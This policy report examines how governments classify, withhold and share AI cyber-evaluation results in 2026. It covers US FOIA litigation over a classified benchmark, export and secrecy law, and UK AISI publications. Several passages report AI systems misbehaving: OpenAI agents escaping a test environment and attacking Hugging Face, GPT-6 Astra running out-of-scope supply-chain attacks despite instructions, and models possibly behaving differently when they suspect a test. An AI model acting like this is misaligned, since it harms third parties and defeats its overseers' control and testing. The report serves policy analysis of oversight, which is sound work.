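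Since November 2026, Executive Order 14438 has required federal contractors to notify and coordinate with the White House before answering congressional requests about their work for the executive branch (Taft, *Executive Order 14438 Creates New Notice And Coordination Requirements For Congressional Requests*, 2026). The order covers procurement contracts but doesn't expressly cover grants or cooperative agreements. It would therefore apply to a firm that an agency hires to test models, but perhaps not to a developer that provides a model under a voluntary agreement.

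### Refusing a request under US law

The US Freedom of Information Act lets any person, including a foreigner, request federal records, but it bars intelligence agencies from giving records to foreign governments in response to a request. A foreign government's AI institute could therefore request records from CAISI but could not get any from the NSA this way.

Four of the Act's exemptions matter most for AI evaluations:

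- **Exemption 1** covers classified information. As Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* sets out, the information must be "in fact properly classified", so a marking is not enough. A requester can ask a judge to check, which Executive Order 13526 alone doesn't allow. Judges can read the records in private but usually defer to the government on national security.
- **Exemption 3** covers information that another statute protects. One such statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects certain threat information that companies share with the government.
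- **Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", including a company. It suits results that a developer hands over. It is a weaker basis for withholding a score that CAISI produced itself, although the same report may contain company secrets.
- **Exemption 5** covers internal deliberations and legal advice. It can protect a memo on how to respond to a score, but facts that an agency can separate from its deliberations generally fall outside it.

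The 2015 Act has an expiry date. Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit group suing for records on the US testing framework, told the court that the statutory protections behind the government's new vulnerability clearinghouse were due to expire on 30 September 2026. If the Act lapses, information shared before then stays protected under its terms.

An agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. But the agency first decides what is separable, and the requester must contest that decision without seeing the document. In October 2026, US officials cited all four exemptions to withhold every record they had found in response to Protect Democracy's request, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a small news site. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release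 Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

### Controlling exports of technical information

Export controls can restrict the sharing of a developer's own results even when classification can't. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or to do certain related work on it.

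A headline judgement or score hardly fits that definition, because nobody can build anything with it. A transcript or an elicitation method comes closer. The regulations specifically cover technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning software that gets around a system's defences to extract data or take over its operation. A transcript that contains a working attack tool might qualify, depending on what the model built.

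The rules for intrusion software exclude vulnerability disclosure. A tester may report a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, and may analyse it with them, even if they are abroad. A foreign AI institute that only wants to check a score wouldn't obviously qualify.

The regulations generally don't cover published information, so a developer might be free to publish something that it would need a licence to send privately to a foreign laboratory. The government can still require a licence for a particular company's products, and the June 2026 export directive on Anthropic's newest models showed that it was willing to restrict access to the models themselves.

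Export controls mainly limit developers and private testers. US agencies have licence exceptions for their own official exports, so export law would probably not stop CAISI from sharing a result with UK AISI.

### Britain

Britain's classification levels, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, come from administrative policy. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes certain damaging disclosures by officials and contractors a crime, and the Freedom of Information Act 2000 governs requests from the public. The 2000 Act applies to UK AISI because it is part of a government department, but does not cover GCHQ.

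Section 23 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act exempts information that came from a listed security body, directly or indirectly, or that relates to one. The exemption is absolute, so a department doesn't have to show harm or weigh the public interest. GCHQ is on the list, so anything its National Cyber Security Centre contributes to a UK AISI evaluation is exempt.

Section 24 covers other information if withholding it is required to safeguard national security. To use section 24, the department must also show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A minister can certify that section 23 or 24 applies, and the certificate is conclusive unless a tribunal overturns it on appeal. A section 24 certificate doesn't settle the public-interest question.

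Section 27 lets the department withhold a finding if disclosure would be likely to harm Britain's relations with another state, or if another state supplied the finding in confidence. In both cases, the department must weigh the public interest. If CAISI gave UK AISI a score in confidence, UK AISI could invoke section 27 without showing that the score itself was dangerous.

All three sections also let a department refuse, subject to conditions, to say whether it holds the information, which can hide that a test took place. None of them forbids UK AISI from publishing voluntarily, although the Official Secrets Act or a promise to a partner might.

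### The European Union

Article 346(1)(a) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state refuse to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. France or Germany could use it to withhold the results of a national cyber evaluation from the European Commission or other member states.

The words "it considers" give the state wide but not unlimited discretion. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice decided a group of cases about customs duties on military imports, in which several governments had relied on an earlier version of the article. The court interpreted the exception strictly and required governments to prove that they needed it. A member state that withheld an evaluation only to protect a national AI company would probably have a weak case.

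The EU's AI Act does not affect member states' national security powers, and it excludes systems that are on the market or in use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency's use of a commercial model therefore doesn't exempt the model from the Act, but the Act gives the Commission no general right to the agency's own tests of it.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply it to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets, public and national security interests, and classified information. It also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if they have an agreement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Commission may therefore share a finding with a country such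 as Japan under such an agreement, but is not required to.

### China

China restricts findings about real software flaws more directly. Three Chinese agencies issued rules on network product vulnerabilities in July 2021, and the rules took effect that September. Vendors must report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. People and organisations that find or collect vulnerabilities may not share undisclosed ones with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's vendor.

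If a Chinese laboratory used an AI model to find an unknown flaw in an American company's product, it could tell the company but not CAISI or UK AISI, even if the governments involved had agreed to cooperate on testing. The US exclusion for vulnerability disclosure is wider because it also covers disclosure to bodies that coordinate a fix.

The 2021 rules don't cover scores or headline judgements, but the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China revised in 2024, may. The law defines state secrets as matters that affect national security and interests, that officials have designated through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. Science and technology are among the fields it lists.

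China's state secrets law does not require that the government own or control the information, as the American rule does, and its duty of secrecy extends to companies and citizens. A Chinese developer therefore has less legal protection than an American one if the state wants to treat the developer's test results as secret. A dangerous result still becomes a state secret only if somebody designates it as one.

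### When country A tells country B

Originator control bars a recipient from passing information on without the consent of the government that supplied it. Suppose country A tests a model, finds a new weakness in industrial control software, and tells country B. B may not warn country C, which runs the same software in its power stations, unless A consents.

1. A gives B the finding in confidence, under an agreement that requires A's consent before B passes it on.
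2. B protects the finding at least as strictly as A requires. If B is the United States, Executive Order 13526 treats the finding as "foreign government information" and presumes that its disclosure would damage national security.
3. C asks B whether it knows of any danger to its power stations. B may not pass on the finding, and may have to avoid confirming that it exists.
4. B asks A for permission. A can agree, refuse, or approve a version without the sensitive details.
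5. If A refuses or doesn't answer, B can't tell C, even if B thinks that the benefit of warning C clearly exceeds the risk.

The rule still applies if B rewrites the finding, because a summary still contains A's information. If B combines findings from A and a fourth country, it may need consent from both. B can share the result of its own test if the test doesn't rely on what A supplied. But B may lack access to the model, and it is difficult to prove that the test was independent once B's testers have read A's report. If A and B tested the model together under a confidential arrangement, US law treats even the results the US produced as foreign government information.

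The rule is reasonable because A might not have told B anything if B could freely tell C, and then neither B nor C would have known about the danger. The drawback is that A decides about a risk to C without having to consider C's interests, and may not even know that C uses the software.

US rules are looser for sharing between domestic agencies. An agency that holds another agency's classified information can normally pass it to a third agency without asking the originator, as long as the recipient has clearance and a need to know and the originator hasn't marked the information as requiring consent.

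Some treaties make originator control a legal duty. NATO's 1997 agreement on the security of information forbids members to disclose classified information it covers to non-NATO countries without the originator's consent. Under a similar rule in EU law, EU institutions can release the most sensitive documents they hold to the public only if the originator agrees.

### Does any treaty require disclosure?

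A broad exception in trade law, Article XXI(a) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), lets a state withhold "any information the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests". GATT covers goods, but the World Trade Organization's agreement on services has an equivalent clause, which is more relevant to AI models sold online.

If a state banned a foreign model because of a secret cyber test and the exporting country challenged the ban, the state could invoke GATT Article XXI(a) and refuse to give the test result to the panel hearing the dispute. In a 2019 case about Russian limits on goods in transit, a panel held that it could review whether a state had met the conditions for using another part of Article XXI. Paragraph (a) has no such conditions, so a panel would have less to review. But a state that withheld its main evidence might find it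 harder to justify the ban.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law comes closer to requiring states to share. Under Article 25, parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about AI developments that could significantly affect those three areas. An evaluation finding about cyber risks to hospitals or elections might qualify. But "as appropriate" leaves the choice largely to each state, and under Article 3 parties don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. States that haven't ratified the convention have no duties under it.

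Customary international law might require a warning in an extreme case. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines it knew were in its waters. By analogy, a state that knew of an imminent AI-run attack from its territory might have to warn the target. B could fulfil that duty by reporting the danger, without giving C the score, the transcript or the test.

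No published treaty clearly obliges a state to give another state a cyber evaluation that it considers sensitive for national security. Secret agreements between intelligence agencies might contain such a duty, but outsiders can't check. Governments could create this duty by treaty, for example by promising to warn each other when a test finds a serious danger to a partner's infrastructure. They would have to decide how it applied to findings received from someone else, since a promise to warn a partner could conflict with an earlier promise to keep those findings confidential.

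## How did the United States restrict its cyber evaluation results in 2026?

Until June 2026, CAISI, a civilian body, was the US government's main source of public information about the abilities of AI models. Executive Order 14409 then gave security agencies the lead role in cyber testing and classified the central test. Officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing at about the same time, and the White House has since refused to release the rules of the new process.

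### CAISI's reports before June

Several of CAISI's public reports compared Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the Chinese developer's models lagged behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption. A later NIST page gave the scores of seven models on two cyber benchmarks. On 1 May 2026, NIST published results for a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of cyber challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini both scored 32%.

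These models were already available, so the May scores gave attackers little help. But a company choosing between an American and a Chinese model could use the comparison without running its own tests.

CAISI also tested models before their release, but its agreements with developers did not entitle the public to the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency on testing. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI built on partnerships that the government had renegotiated to fit instructions from the commerce secretary and the White House's AI Action Plan. The new agreements allowed testing before and after release, and evaluators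 from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. CAISI chose what to publish, so officials could stop publishing results without changing any law or contract.

### The classified benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers to submit models. The departments were the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was only one of the bodies they had to consult.

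The process has six parts:

1. The three departments develop a benchmarking process to assess "advanced cyber capabilities". The process is classified.
2. The NSA director decides on the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
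4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under confidentiality terms.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
6. The departments share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate".

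Section 3 doesn't name any foreign government as a recipient of the assessments, but it doesn't forbid sharing with one. An official could count UK AISI staff as "researchers", though the words "as appropriate" leave that decision to the United States. Trusted partners get the model but not the government's findings about it, so a foreign government that became a trusted partner would still have to run its own tests, and might start a month after the Americans. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond.

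The order also leaves the NSA director's powers unclear. It mentions both the threshold and the sharing of assessments, then gives "such a determination" to the director. The most natural reading is that the director sets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it more broadly, so that the director also decides whether a particular model meets the threshold. Writing to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, interpreted the order as letting the director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers (Budd 2026). If Budd is right, a partner government that wants a finding needs the consent of the head of an intelligence agency. On the narrowest reading, the order doesn't settle who decides whether to share findings.

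Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, criticised the order in Tech Policy Press for its lack of oversight. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. She also pointed out that developers without security clearance might not learn how their own models had scored. But she gave the main argument for classifying the benchmark, which is that it prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

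Section 3 rules out a compulsory licence, so developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers refused, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. That is a reason to limit access to the raw material, but publishing a short summary would add little to the risk.

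### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The article, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited people familiar with the matter. They said that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials, and that the White House had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued testing models and working with other agencies.

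No named official confirmed the instruction. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it, replying that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. According to the article, some administration officials resented Cairncross' growing influence and thought the order had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. If the sources were among these officials, they had a motive to present the halt as an attempt to gain control. The article is therefore better evidence that officials gave the instruction than of why they gave it.

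Budd asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. OpenAI had also talked to officials about preserving CAISI's role, according to the Journal's sources.

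The administration didn't publicly explain how CAISI's reports endangered security. One possible reason is that published scores could help outsiders locate the secret threshold. Suppose CAISI reports 46% for one model and 71% for another, and a delayed release suggests that only the second is covered. If the classified test ranks models in roughly the same way, the threshold lies between the two models. A developer that wanted to avoid review could then aim just below it. This would justify temporarily withholding some scores near the threshold, but not stopping reports on models that are clearly weaker or whose weights anyone can already download.

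CAISI had published at least one new cyber assessment by around late July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presented a joint evaluation with Britain of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. The page described the release of the model's weights, due by 27 July, as upcoming, so the two institutes probably wrote it before the US framework was finished.

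Either the halt had ended early or it had never applied to everything. The Kimi K3 assessment doesn't show whether CAISI can again publish results about American models, especially unreleased ones. A report on a Chinese model doesn't expose an American developer's secrets or reveal how capable the best unreleased American model is, so an administration that wanted to keep American companies' results private would have little reason to suppress it.

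In the same month, NIST introduced a platform called AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, described it as a source of exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. Such data can improve tests, but the launch is not evidence that CAISI has resumed its reports on cyber abilities.

### A framework for invited companies

Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration met its 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework. White House staff went over it with invited companies on 4 August. Smaller and open-source AI companies were generally not included in these conversations.

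Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on that meeting. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excluded open models and stated that nothing in it restricted them after release. During the 30-day review, models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release.

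That last request makes a finding more useful, because a model can change a great deal between an early version and its release. Open models are excluded, although testing them before release may be more important, because a government has the least power to later restrict a model that anyone can download. By the next day, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering including open models.

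The terms reported in the press cover how models are handled, but not who receives the results, how long the results stay secret or whether a developer may publish its own score on the classified benchmark. A foreign government would most want to know these details, which the seven-page framework may or may not address.

Officials said they were keeping the framework private for national security reasons and because it was still evolving, according to The Daily Signal. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the statement on 3 August that the framework was complete. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the companies had come to Washington to review the current draft. The administration may have finished a first version and expected to revise it. But governments often publish drafts marked as such, and companies were already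 making decisions based on this one.

### The lawsuit

On 7 August 2026 the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the programme. It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the order had called for. The White House had launched GOLD EAGLE in July with a short press release that named no participating company.

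The agencies were slow to respond, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) blamed limited resources and gave no date. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) said it couldn't accept a request sent as an attachment and asked the sender to paste the text into an email. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had not acknowledged the requests by the end of the month.

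Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to speed up the release. Its *Complaint* (2026) expressly left out the classified benchmark and the threshold. The case therefore concerns the rules for testing and access, and even a complete victory would not reveal how any model scored.

Protect Democracy argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, because the government applied the framework again whenever a company prepared a new model. It also pointed to the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment. The group said evaluators working on this kind of failure couldn't tell whether the government's review tested for it, or whether their safeguards conflicted with federal requirements. About six weeks after the attack, OpenAI and two independent evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, published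 detailed reports on it. The reports show that detailed disclosure is possible after a serious cyber incident. They are weaker evidence about unreleased models, because OpenAI was explaining an attack that was already public.

OSTP sent 132 pages in September. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The pages did show that OSTP director Michael Kratsios and chief technology officer Ethan Klein had taken part in the discussions.

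In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes. ONCD replied for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records, with 60 pages in total, and refused to release any part of them. The small news site Bot Mutiny gave the most detailed account of the letter and its index:

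| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1 (classified information), 3 (another statute) and 5 (internal deliberations and legal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, cited as the record of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential business information) |

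The index listed no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

The Information reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. If the agreement only settled which records the agencies would search for, the government could still claim exemptions for the records it found.

The use of Exemption 1 for the framework conflicts with the White House official's August remark implying that it was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, part of the document may have been classified from the start, or the government may have classified it after the request arrived, as the general rules allow. A judge could ask when the classification took place and who approved it.

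Applying the same exemption to the messages is also puzzling, because officials had already sent them to AI companies. If the recipients had no clearance, the government would find it hard to argue that it had properly classified the names.

Exemption 4 is a better fit for the names of the trusted partners. The government said it had taken them from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. Customer lists are commercially valuable, and a public list would also tell thieves which organisations held an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities. But this doesn't explain why the government can't publish the criteria for choosing partners, or the number of partners in each industry. The first message is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was apparently approving partners before it had finished the rules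 for approving them.

Exemption 5 fits the draft executive order, which included discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It fits the framework less well, because officials had described it as finished and shown it to companies. The government also relied on the presidential communications privilege. The Daily Signal reported that Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had filed his own request, argued in August that ONCD and the agencies implementing the framework had no executive privilege.

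When Bot Mutiny reported on the letter on 6 November, it had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

### Who checks the classified process?

The administration's best argument is that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* reported that the White House had argued this and said that national security tests could contain classified information. Most of the critics accept secrecy for the benchmark. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works."

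More than two dozen organisations took a similar position in a letter to the president on 9 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted the government to publish its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also feared that rules known only to the largest companies would strengthen those companies' hold on the market.

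"Standards" could include the threshold, and publishing it would make it easier for a developer to stay just below it. The other items carry less risk. A rule that reviewers must log each use of a model, or that a developer can appeal a decision, doesn't help anyone carry out an attack.

A participating company can read the framework but may still have trouble contesting a result. If the NSA tells a developer that its model is covered, the developer may not know which tests the model passed or whether the testers made a mistake. The scheme is voluntary, so the company could ignore the result. But the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend its newest models, and other developers may doubt that they can refuse without consequences.

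The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark misses a type of attack, the director may wrongly conclude that a dangerous model isn't covered. The same mistake would then affect the test, the threshold and the decision, and no qualified outside body would be able to notice it. The federation recommended using independent assessors with secure facilities and leaving the final decision to cleared federal agencies.

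Its description may somewhat overstate the NSA's power. The order requires the director to consult other named officials, and the framework reportedly spreads the review across several offices. On the narrow reading of the order, the director sets the threshold but doesn't necessarily decide each case. Still, the officials consulted can't block a decision, and they work for the same administration. One might expect CISA, whose job is defence, to argue for warning the public about a dangerous model. But the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, noted that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, and had been without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office.

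Jake Taylor, whom El-Mallawany identified as CAISI's founding director, argued in August for public, standardised testing tools. According to her summary of his essay, he said the benefit of trusted and independent standards outweighed any risk from disclosing them. This is a stronger claim than the coalition's, since developers could train for a public test. CAISI could publish results from open tests while the NSA ran the classified one, which would be close to the arrangement Budd asked for.

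Congress could require such a division, or at least demand the framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, called the decision to block the framework's release disappointing. Congress already had proposals on testing AI models. The Congressional Research Service mentioned a bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft with rules on transparency and security testing.

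Congress also has some leverage through GOLD EAGLE, because the clearinghouse depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and legislators could insist on reading the rules before each renewal of the Act. Protect Democracy told the court that a senior official had said at the launch that the effort was "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. The Act's protections for companies had already lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025, and Congress had since extended them only for short periods.

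## What do Britain and the European Union publish and hold back?

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also works with a signals-intelligence agency, but it kept publishing cyber scores for named models throughout 2026. The institute has no legal power over the developers whose models it tests. The European Union gave its AI Office such power, but the Office is not known to have published a report that includes a cyber score.

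UK AISI says on its blog that it shares "many of" its tools and findings so that everyone can benefit. That wording allows for unpublished findings but doesn't explain how the institute chooses them. The institute describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of AI risks, so the public is not its main audience, and ministers have seen some results before the public.

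### From unnamed to named models

In May 2024 UK AISI published its first technical results, on cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities, without naming the models. Later that year it published joint pre-deployment evaluations with its US counterpart that did name them: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 was less specific. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the report drew on tests of over 30 models and presented aggregated results to illustrate high-level trends. UK AISI said the tasks shown were representative subsets of its full suite.

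By spring 2026, UK AISI was regularly publishing scores for individual models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives pass rates on UK AISI's expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. It also reports that GPT-5.5 finished the institute's 32-step range in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, UK AISI put the figure at 3 of 10 without explaining the difference. The institute may have rerun the test or scored an attempt differently, but outsiders can't tell which without the logs.

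Some results come out late. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, and compared this with a gap of 6 to 10 months from internal evaluations of models released between January and September 2025. At least one model's name has also stayed secret. The New York Times agreed to leave it out for safety reasons in a profile of the institute, which The Star republished as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

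### How fast is cyber ability growing?

UK AISI's most widely quoted figure is a doubling time for the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. It calculates this in four steps:

1. It assigns each task in a suite of narrow tests the time a human expert would need.
2. It runs each model on the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. From the success rates, it estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes.
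4. It fits an exponential curve to the results of the most capable models at each date. If the doubling time is T months, the task length grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year.

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that figure the following month, when the *Trends Report* came out. By February 2026 the institute's internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year, but it did not publish that estimate with its method until May.

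In the meantime, ministers used a similar number in a letter to businesses on 15 April, warning that AI cyber capabilities were doubling roughly every four months, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. That would mean eightfold growth a year. The ministers may have rounded the institute's estimate or allowed for newer models, and businesses had no published method to check the number against for about a month. The warning also covered cyber capability as a whole, while the institute had estimated only the length of tasks.

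The May post lets readers judge how reliable the estimate is. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. UK AISI used METR's data to calculate a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

The institute did not release the tasks or transcripts with the post and gave no reason in it. It may have wanted to keep the tasks out of training data. Doing so would matter less now for the longest tasks, because Mythos Preview completed all six every time. But the institute still needs the suite to compare weaker models, including open ones.

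### The two Astra reports

On 28 September 2026 UK AISI published findings about attacks that a model carried out against instructions. Before the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the testers put it in a simulation and switched off its cyber safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after the testers made the limits more explicit. UK AISI said the test's main weakness was that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

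This finding is a warning to people who use the model honestly as well as to those who defend against attackers, so the case for publishing it is stronger than for an ordinary capability score. It was also partly public already. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, had described UK AISI's evaluation by 8 September, almost three weeks before the institute's own post.

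| Finding | Released | Not released with it | Reason given for the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 8 months, December 2025 | The estimate and aggregated results | The full task suite and transcripts | None for the tasks or transcripts; the aggregates were meant to show high-level trends |
| Doubling time of 4.7 months, May 2026 | The estimate, results for named models, token limit and sources of error | Task contents and transcripts | None |
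| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The headline judgement, rates for three named models, types of behaviour and test conditions | Full transcripts and the simulation, as far as press coverage shows | None reported |

UK AISI went further in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December with a technical report. It had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences than its earlier ranges and no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute also published costs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

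The published test conditions make the result less alarming than the scores alone would. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers had intended. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, and it lacked recent patches. Readers could not have taken these conditions into account if UK AISI had published only the headline result.

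Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute believes the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". This probably means that the scores are minimum figures, rather than that the institute has secret results, because it also said that larger budgets, better scaffolds or human guidance could improve them.

The report's timing limited what it could reveal. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale two weeks earlier, with safeguards that the tested version lacked. The day before publication, the Prime Minister gave a speech on AI, having already received the findings.

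### What the National Cyber Security Centre contributes

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, helped review the security design of Zero Energy. UK AISI had built its harder ranges since April in consultation with the NCSC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. After a test, UK AISI publishes the measurement and the NCSC bases advice on it.

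In December the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, told organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix flaws within hours rather than days. He expected open models to have abilities like Astra's during 2027. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He based this on security practices the NCSC commonly sees, so the public got a conclusion that rested partly on an intelligence agency's experience, without the underlying cases. But he warned that the test didn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

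Developers have often published findings about safeguards themselves. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI models without guardrails and unreleased versions of its safeguards, mainly for work on biological misuse, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. That September, OpenAI and Anthropic published their own accounts of what British and American testers had found. Anthropic said that one way around its protections was so serious that it restructured its whole safeguard system.

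Developers have this influence because their cooperation is optional. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the company's agreements with both bodies voluntary. In October 2026 the British government promised stronger protections against AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans gave regulators no new powers and placed no obligations on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

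### Has publication caused any harm?

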